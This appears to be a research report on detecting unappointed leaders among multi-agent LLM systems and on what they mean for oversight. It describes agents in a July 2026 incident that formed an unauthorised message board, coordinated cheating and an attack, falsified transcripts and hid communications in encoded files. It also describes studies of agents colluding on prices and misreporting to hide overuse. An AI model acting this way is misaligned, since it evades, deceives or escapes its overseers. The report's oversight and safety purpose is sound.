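A null model shows how much difference to expect by chance. The simplest version shuffles the agents' names among the messages and recalculates the divergence, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the agents probably differ. Riedl also used a second shuffle, which keeps each agent's sequence of guesses intact but shifts it in time relative to the others. This preserves the agents' habits but destroys any coordination between them, so it tests whether they respond to one another.

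A role also has to last, and one way to check this is to split the record in half and compare each agent's second half with its own first half and with the other agents' first halves. If an agent differs from its earlier self by 0.05 bits and from the others by 0.30 bits, it has kept a distinctive pattern. The check works best when both halves contain similar work, because an agent that wrote code in the morning and tested it in the afternoon may have been following the project's schedule.

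### A log of six agents

Six agents are moving a library's catalogue to new software. Ash starts by giving six orders, but the others follow only one, when Fir checks the backup. Beech then tells Cedar to convert the old records, Elm to test the search page and Ash to write a guide for librarians. Cedar keeps some of the records and asks Fir and Oak to convert the rest. The agents complete all five tasks that Beech and Cedar assign.

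| Agent | Messages sent | Replies received | Orders given | Orders followed | Completed tasks that trace back to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 24 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Beech | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cedar | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Elm | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fir | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ash has the largest message share, at 40%. It also receives the most replies, which is the simplest measure of network centrality. A more elaborate version gives more weight to replies from agents that are themselves central, using the same eigenvector calculation as DeGroot's model. Either version of centrality can give a high score to an agent that asks many questions.

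The tree of assignments points to Beech as the leader. Cedar's orders to Fir and Oak trace back to Beech, so Beech set five of the six completed tasks in motion. The tracing has to follow tasks as well as agents. Ash ordered Fir to do the backup check before Beech gave Ash an order about a different job, so someone who only drew arrows between agents would wrongly credit Beech with the check.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is distributed:

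G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σ *x*ᵢ).

The coefficient is 0 when all *n* agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. In this log it is 0.30 for messages and 0.61 for orders followed. It doesn't identify the leader, and it is unreliable when counts are small. If each of the six followed orders had come from a randomly chosen agent, the coefficient would be 0.61 or higher 21% of the time. If each of the 60 messages had come from a randomly chosen agent, some agent would send 24 or more in only about one log in 10,000. The log is therefore long enough to show that Ash talks more than the others, but too short to show that orders come mainly from one agent.

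Comparing followed orders with ignored ones is more informative. The agents followed six of the 11 orders. Of the 462 ways to choose six orders from 11, only six (1.3%) include just one of Ash's, and 56 (12%) include all three of Beech's. This is good evidence that the agents tended to ignore Ash, though its orders may have been vague or badly timed. The evidence that they gave Beech special treatment is weak. A longer log could settle the question.

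### Predicting one agent from another

Time-lagged prediction can detect influence that doesn't involve explicit orders. If one agent's earlier messages help predict what another will write next, the first may be influencing the second. Transfer entropy measures the improvement in bits. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapt it to text by having a language model make the predictions:

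STE(Y→X) = average of [log₂ *p*(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ *p*(X | X⁻, Z⁻)].

X is the target's next message, and X⁻, Y⁻ and Z⁻ are the earlier messages from the target, the source and everyone else, respectively. To get the second probability, the program has the model predict X without the source's messages.

In a test on 300 human conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, transfer entropy was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction. On average, taking the persuader's messages into account made each token of the other person's replies about 3.2 times as probable (2^1.7).

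But an agent can make replies predictable without directing anybody. Someone who asks "Which files did you test?" will probably get a list of files. In the library log, Ash could easily have the highest transfer entropy. The measure can also miss persuasion. In the charity conversations, personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower scores, but they may still have been persuasive.

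A shared source of information can also make one agent appear to influence another when it doesn't. If two agents read the same test result and one mentions it first, the first message will help predict the second unless the predictive model also includes the test result. *CASPIAN* (2026) calculates a form of transfer entropy while a group is running, separately for each sender, receiver and channel. The channels include shared memory and tools, so the method may detect an agent that influences others by writing a file. The paper calls the result "causal influence" but defines this as predictive dependence, so a high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that one agent influenced another.

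When agents express opinions as numbers, researchers can fit an averaging model to them. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* estimated agents' average susceptibility to their peers at over 80%. This means the agents were open to influence in general, but the average doesn't identify which peers influenced them.

### Rerunning the group without an agent

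Reruns are the most direct way to test influence. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the basic formula for deleting one event *e* from a run *τ*:

ΔU(*e*) = U(*τ*) − U(*τ* without *e*),

where U measures how well the run turned out. The same subtraction works for an agent. If a group succeeds in 70% of runs with an agent and 40% without it, the difference is 30 percentage points. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 15 points, so even this large effect would be only just detectable.

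Removing an agent also takes away a worker, so a fall in performance doesn't prove that the group lost a leader. Another agent may also take over, making the original leader seem unimportant. Altering messages is a more precise test than removing agents. In the library group, a researcher could restart the run many times from just before Beech's order to Cedar. Some reruns would keep the order as it was, some would put the same words under Ash's name, and some would replace it with an irrelevant message of similar length. If Cedar converts the records in all three versions, the order made no difference. If Cedar converts them only when the order comes from Beech, it is deferring to Beech.

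Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used several such controls in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a study of groups of three identical agents. Because agents sometimes change their answers without outside influence, the researchers compared each debate with a "reflection" condition, in which agents reconsidered the same questions without seeing one another's messages. They also removed either the answer or the reasoning from a message. In another test, they presented the same text as the recipient's own instead of another agent's, which substantially changed its influence.

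They also found a reason to distrust agents' explanations of why they followed someone. They made agents running Qwen3.5-9B answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 65.4% of the cases where an agent went on to change its answer, this immediate answer was already the new one. The figure was 22.3% in the reflection condition. Much of the written reasoning may therefore have justified a choice the agent had already made. A line such as "We should obey collective", from the July 2026 incident, is evidence of deference but may not reveal its cause.

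If two agents give the same instruction, removing either instruction may change nothing, although removing both would. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles this overlap with Shapley values, which average an event's contribution over every sequence in which the events could be added. Two interchangeable instructions would each get half the credit. The method also resamples a step many times and compares the whole range of outcomes.

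*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test, which counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. This can wrongly implicate harmless steps, because some reruns succeed by luck. If each rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the replacement, five attempts would produce at least one success 41% of the time.

A rerun may also differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when the failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states left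 out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every divergence.

This test shows why an altered run needs unaltered reruns for comparison. It doesn't show how often replay errors mislead researchers, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and the final score never changed. Kwak removed another source of random variation by generating each team's first answers once and reusing them under every leadership style.

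### Finding a few coordinators among 1,200 agents

Nobody can read every transcript from a large group, and a random sample will usually miss a small number of coordinators. If 11 of 1,200 agents are coordinators, the probability that a random sample of 30 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 11/1,200)³⁰ ≈ 24%.

Raising this to 95% would require a sample of about 285.

Followers are much easier to find than leaders. If 30% of the agents have received tasks that trace back to one coordinator, a sample of 30 transcripts would include nine of them on average, and would miss them all with probability 0.7³⁰, or about one in 44,000. Even a sample of ten would include at least one follower 97% of the time. An investigator can then look up which agent sent each task, where that agent got it, and so on, until several chains meet at the same agent.

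Both figures come from the July 2026 incident, but the 11 coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and the 30% refers to assignments from PHASEONE[big]. Tracing upward works best for coordinators that direct many agents. If a coordinator had directed only three of the 1,200 agents, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them just 7% of the time.

The method also depends on nearly complete records. If gaps in the records are independent and an investigator can trace 93% of messages to their senders, a chain of three orders will be traceable about 80% of the time. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI could trace only 25% of a sample of messages about the attack to agents in that set. At that rate, a chain of three orders would be traceable less than 2% of the time.

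### Attributing a failure to one agent

When a group fails, developers often want to know which agent was responsible, and researchers have tested whether language models can identify that agent from the log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails, and the responsible agent as the one whose action at that step led to the failure.

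Models have had difficulty identifying which agent caused a task to fail, and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025), the best method tested named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step was better for finding the step. *AgenTracer*, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate. A small model trained for the task beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%.

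Newer methods have improved on these results, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that they were markedly less accurate at identifying steps than agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because agents act more than once. If one agent took half the steps, choosing a step at random would name that agent half the time. High agent accuracy may therefore partly reflect a tendency to blame the busiest agent.

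Testing these methods requires failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, creates them by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure. Real failures are often less clear because several agents may contribute to them. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of the constructed runs have more than one acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds its benchmark around multiple perspectives on each failure.

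The agent that made the fatal mistake isn't necessarily the leader. If Beech had told Cedar to use the wrong file format, the damage would have appeared in Cedar's work. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model not to blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. This rule requires knowing who gave the instructions, so it helps to trace assignments before blaming any agent.

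Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that an analyst can't tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or only accompanied it. They cite a 2025 study of 150 runs that found failures to check work even in many successful runs. Someone who looked only at the failed runs might conclude that poor checking caused the failures.

### False leaders and hidden ones

Shared prompts can make one agent look as if others are copying it. Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name, and whichever posted it first could appear to have led the other 17. Running the agents without communication shows how often they would match anyway. Speaking order can also make an agent look as if others are copying it, and shuffling the order would reveal this.

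Differences between models can also resemble leadership. *Who Is the Influencer?* placed large, medium and small models from the same family in groups of 24 and gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label. Agents met in random pairs, one said a label, and the other added it to its memory. In all seven families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. With only two models, the stronger one's label won in 67% to 83% of runs, depending on the family. With three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, fairly close to chance. In a mixed group, the agent that usually prevails may therefore owe its influence to its underlying model rather than to anything that happened in the group.

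*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) guards against mistaking a model's own habits for its partner's influence. It records how each model writes when talking to a copy of itself, then measures how far the model departs from this baseline when talking to a different model. By this measure, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' use of bold type and phrases for ending a conversation, though this kind of influence hardly makes it a leader.

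Analysts should also compare an agent's share of influence with its share of opportunities. In records of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases used that route, so the figure mostly reflected the test's design. Similarly, an agent that sends 80% of the orders is unremarkable if the harness lets only that agent contact most of the group.

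A leader can also go unnoticed because its messages are missing from the records. Even a small gap can matter if it contains the message that set the plan. OpenAI estimates that the main message board captured at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package system that hosted it, but some agents also exchanged files on outside services.

An agent that changes names splits its influence across several identities, so it helps to match messages to transcripts. Influence through shared files is harder to see. The founder of the message board passed its notes to PHASEONE[big] as an encoded file, which a count of orders would miss. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489 (77%), but inspected far fewer. Logs that record who opened each file would help, as would searching later work for copied passages. Such a search could detect an agent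 like gyldenia in Minecraft, whose fix ended up in hundreds of other programs.

### What designers can detect now

While a group is running, designers can see which agents assign work and whose assignments others complete, if the harness gives every agent a fixed ID and every task a number. They can then set an alert for any agent that directs an unusually large share of the work without being appointed to. This doesn't require a language model to interpret anything.

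Detection is less reliable when agents give orders in ordinary conversation. In the incident, about 5% of the messages that the investigators could classify were plans, assignments, holds or similar commands. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about half of its alerts would be false. Transfer entropy can also suggest which agents to watch. None of these methods can reliably show, in real time, whether an agent is deferring to another or has been persuaded by a good reason.

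Designers with complete logs can usually work out afterwards who directed whom, even when nobody appointed the coordinator. They can also test whether differences between agents lasted and whether chance could explain them. Wijk and colleagues weighted messages from 1 to 5 by how much each reader seemed to change course, which helps separate influential messages from frequent ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these scores with no record of what the readers would have done without the messages.

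Researchers still need reruns to show that an agent's influence caused the others' behaviour. Reruns are practical for short experiments but much harder for an incident that lasted several days and involved a model that is no longer available. Designers can often identify a coordinator from logs alone, but they can't yet rely on a language model to find the exact step where a group went wrong.

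## What an unappointed leader means for oversight

People who oversee a group of agents usually plan which agent directs the others, what each may do, and whose work needs review. If the agents start following a different leader, those limits and reviews may apply to the wrong agent. Suppose a company reads every instruction from the appointed coordinator but only 2% of the messages between workers. If the workers begin taking instructions from one another, the company will see only about 2% of those instructions.

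Most of the evidence on what can go wrong comes from groups whose designers chose the structure. It shows how errors, permissions and responsibility move through a group, but applying it to a leader that nobody appointed requires further argument.

### Errors and bad aims reach more agents

An error spreads when one agent passes it on and the next accepts it as valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. It is more likely when agents hand over work in free text, where a mistake can look valid in many ways, and when they all run on the same model and share its blind spots.

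*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured this by planting a false statement in the instructions of the agent that receives a group's task, then counting how many agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the statement spread one agent at a time. When they all worked through a central agent, it spread to all the workers once that agent accepted it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) shows mathematically that the effect of an error depends on where it starts, how the agents are connected, and which agent's output counts as the final answer. An agent that gains followers can therefore do more damage with the same mistake, even if it is as reliable as before.

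Using copies of one model can make this worse. Suppose a leader gives a bad instruction to four agents, and each one that accepts it passes it to four more, so it can reach up to 20 agents. If every agent has an independent 25% chance of rejecting the instruction, an average of 12 will accept it (3 + 9). If the agents share blind spots, they may all accept it or all reject it. All 20 will then accept it 75% of the time, for an average of 15.

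A mistaken aim can spread in the same way, as PHASEONE[big]'s false belief about the scorer did in the July 2026 incident. Removing the source may come too late, since De Marzo and colleagues found that a few adversarial agents could shift a group irreversibly, with the change lasting after they stopped trying to influence it.

None of this evidence compares appointed leaders with unappointed ones, so the claim that an unappointed leader is more dangerous is supported only by argument. If designers check the appointed coordinator's messages most carefully, they are less likely to catch an error that starts with another agent.

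### Permission passes to agents nobody approved

A person may authorise agent A, which asks agent B for help, and B then calls an online service. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the software company Permit.io, points out that the service often receives B's credentials but not the limits the person originally set.

For example, a manager lets agent A look up one customer's order to answer a complaint. A asks agent B to find out what has gone wrong with recent orders. B has access to the whole customer database, so its request passes every check, and the agents are now reading the records of customers the manager never mentioned.

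An unappointed leader makes oversight harder because it can use its followers' permissions. Suppose one agent can only read code, a second can edit it, and a third can publish it. If the second and third do what the first asks, the first can effectively change and release software, although no person gave any single agent the power to do both. A list of each agent's permissions would not show that the first agent has this combined access.

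Some systems also create their own sub-agents for particular tasks, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists repeated delegation across changing networks of agents among the cases that authorisation systems will have to handle.

The claim that limits get lost along the way rests mostly on how credentials work, and Permit.io sells products that address the problem. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports some experimental evidence that passing a task from one agent to another can create a safety risk, even when both are individually aligned and neither is malicious. In the related July incident, agents treated a peer's GO as permission, although no person had authorised that peer to give it.

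### Responsibility becomes hard to place

An agent in a group may ignore a problem because it seems to be another agent's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders who could not message one another.

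The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only 27 of them, the fewest that would reach 95%, would cost an average of $1,445.

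Single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice, even though a team got credit if any of its nine agents did these things. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for all three behaviours across their models, the gap fell to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

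Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain most of the gap, but the evidence has weaknesses. The language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each program's performance results, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models.

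These teams had an appointed manager, but that wasn't enough to prevent the problem. Nobody was specifically responsible for making sure the finished program was safe.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, describe groups whose working structure came to differ from their formal one. In a simulated consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in messages. The objectors remained on the team but no longer influenced its proposals.

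In one software team, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. Someone checking the records would find a completed review, although the reviewer had exercised no real oversight. This example shows how oversight can fail, but not how often.

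People may also struggle to assign responsibility afterwards. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of the five-country guidance, says that connections between agents can obscure where a failure began. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol helped investigators read the records of an incident it had taken part in. The investigators don't believe it deceived them about the incident, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they had no way to confirm this.

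The difficulty grows when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems, and noted that users may have competing goals. Suppose Ana's agent deletes a shared file because Ben's agent told it to. Ana, Ben, the agents' developers and the company that connected the agents might all deny responsibility. A good log could show what happened, but not who should pay for the damage.

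### Tests of one agent don't predict the group

An agent tested alone has nobody to lead, follow or leave a problem to. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams on ten consulting scenarios and two software tasks, all of which set business goals against ethical ones. They scored ethics from 0 to 1, mainly by how well the results fitted the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents running the same model:

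| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but stayed the same on the third. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap.

Single agents refused the consulting tasks more often than teams did, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers excluded refusals, 78% of the gap in ethics scores for Opus 4.1 remained. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams.

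Later models did not reliably solve the problem. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams running Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points below a single agent on safety in the sepsis task, but only 3 points below in the news task. For Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points in the sepsis task and between 12 and 17 in the news task. Even testing the whole group on one task would therefore have been a poor way to predict its behaviour on the other.

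These results don't show that good agents become bad in groups. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, no study of this kind has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The tasks also forced a choice between conflicting goals, and teams generally gave up some safety for better business results.

The results also don't show that the choice of leader causes the gap. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and connections, and found that structure made little difference. Hierarchies and teams built around a central agent scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value.

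### Why a visible leader can help

If people know which agent is leading, they can ask it for an explanation, correct its plan or stop it. In a group without a leader, they may have to correct every agent separately. Such a group can also fail even if no agent misleads it. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, for example, agents that chose roles at the same time often chose the same ones.

Agents can also all make the same bad choice with no ringleader to remove. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

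Srinivasan and colleagues' attempts to close the safety gap provide the best evidence for giving one agent authority over others. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. In the consulting task, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent score.

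Telling coders to take safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. A coder working on one part of the program may never discover that the whole program is unsafe, so it has nothing to report. The safety lead, by contrast, had to look at the finished system and had the power to repair it. The evidence supports making one agent responsible for the outcome more than it supports giving every team a manager.

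### Three ways to design a group

The best structure depends partly on which failure designers most want to prevent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A leader may help with miscoordination, where agents share a goal but get in one another's way. It would help less against collusion, because colluding agents already coordinate, and a leader might help them do it better.

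One option is to appoint a leader and limit its powers. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes a central agent that receives authenticated requests and passes work to specialists only if it is within the agreed scope. People then know where instructions should come from, and an instruction from any other agent is a warning sign. Designers can also require a person's approval before the leader assigns certain kinds of work.

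The main drawback is that the group depends on one agent. Errors spread quickly from the centre, and Dochkina calls a central coordinator a single point of failure. A leader may also misuse information that others lack. In the shared-resource simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, the leader could misreport the harvest to hide its own overuse. Rival candidates could challenge the leader when earlier figures became available, and voters could replace it. Designers could add similar checks by letting a second agent or a person see the same records as the leader.

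Appointing a leader doesn't ensure that the other agents follow it, so designers who appoint one still need to check whose instructions the agents carry out.

A second option is to keep the group flat and restrict communication. This leaves fewer ways for errors to spread and makes it harder for any agent to gain a large following. If the agents don't see one another's answers, their agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct, though copies of one model may still make the same mistakes.

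Restricting communication doesn't always prevent coordination. Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs compete to sell at the best price. When they could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct way to communicate, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Agents may also look for connections that designers didn't intend, as they did in July.

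Restricting communication can also block useful warnings. The coders in the original sepsis teams could not talk to one another. Adding a group chat narrowed the safety gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but it didn't help reliably across models and tasks. Morris adds that a leaderless swarm is hard to stop but easy to mislead, because the rest may follow a few compromised members. This claim is based on animals and drones, so it applies to language model agents only by analogy.

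The third option is to let the agents form their own structure and record it as it forms. Agents can then change roles when the work changes, without waiting for a person to redesign the group. The success of Dochkina's sequential teams partly supports this option, although the agents did not choose the order in which they worked.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina proposes dividing an autonomous organisation's decisions into three rings:

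- Only people can change the organisation's mission and values, or an agent's right to sit out a task.
- Agents can propose changes to standards, including how the organisation measures performance and conducts audits, but people must approve them.
- Agents can change working methods, such as the size of a batch of work, by themselves and test which version works best.

Dochkina proposes that people should have more control over why the organisation does something, and agents more control over how. Dochkina calls the proposal theoretical and has not tested it in a working organisation.

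The rings may be difficult to keep separate. Suppose agents can set the value above which a transaction goes to an auditor, and they raise it from $100 to $10,000 to save time. They have changed only a working method, but most transactions no longer go through the audit that people approved. Leadership raises the same problem. An agent that begins by suggesting how to divide the work may end up deciding which goals get attention, and the proposal doesn't specify when the agent would need a person's approval.

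Recording the structure helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The July message board formed within hours, so a daily review could have come too late. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do.

No experiment has compared all three designs on the same tasks. For work where mistakes could do serious harm, the evidence best supports an appointed safety lead, narrow permissions for every agent, and a record of who is actually directing the work. Letting agents form their own structure is easier to justify when mistakes do little harm and people can reverse them.

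### Advice from governments and companies

The five-country guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that helped write it, lists emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks. Limiting access is useful whichever agent ends up leading, because it limits what the leader's followers can do. It doesn't stop agents from combining their permissions, so designers also need to consider what the agents could do together.

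Standards for identifying agents are less settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks how companies should identify agents and what information each identity should include. It also argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. In the example of the deleted file, these credentials would show that the instruction came from an agent working for Ben.

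Anthropic suggests that a central forum might let agents agree on shared practices, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motivations and underlying model. Agents can also misuse a forum, as they did when they organised cheating on the July message board. If people set up and monitored the forum, they could at least see which agents gain influence.

### Measures that follow from the evidence

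Logs should preserve who instructed whom. They should give each task a number and record its sender, its recipient, the task it came from, and any limits a person set. An investigator could then trace an action back through several agents to the original request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that an agent's written reasoning can help reveal the cause of an incident, but warns that penalising bad reasoning in training can teach models to hide it. Designers should store logs where agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

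The system should also authenticate instructions so that a recipient knows which agent sent them. It should separately check that the sender has the authority to give those instructions, since a signature doesn't establish that. When an agent passes work on, the original limits should still apply. For example, if a request carries permission to read one customer's order, every agent that handles it should be able to read only that order.

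Designers should test whole groups with the models, tools and communication channels they plan to use. They could give different agents a harmless false instruction and measure how far it spreads, as *From Spark to Fire* did with a false statement. They also need repeated runs, because a different leader may emerge each time. If a harmful coordinator appeared in 5% of runs, designers would have a 60% chance of missing it in ten runs, and they would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

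Designers need a plan for stopping a coordinator. Shutting it down does not cancel the tasks it has already assigned, and its followers may keep passing them on. In one of Dochkina's experiments, groups of 32 agents recovered their performance within one round after losing a central agent. Such recovery helps a company keep its service running, but it also means that removing a leader may not stop a group that is doing harm.

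A plan for stopping the coordinator should specify who can pause the whole group, which tasks to cancel, which permissions to withdraw and which agent, if any, takes over. Designers can rehearse the plan in a test. They should check that useful work can continue without the coordinator when they want it to, and that every agent stops when they pause the whole group.
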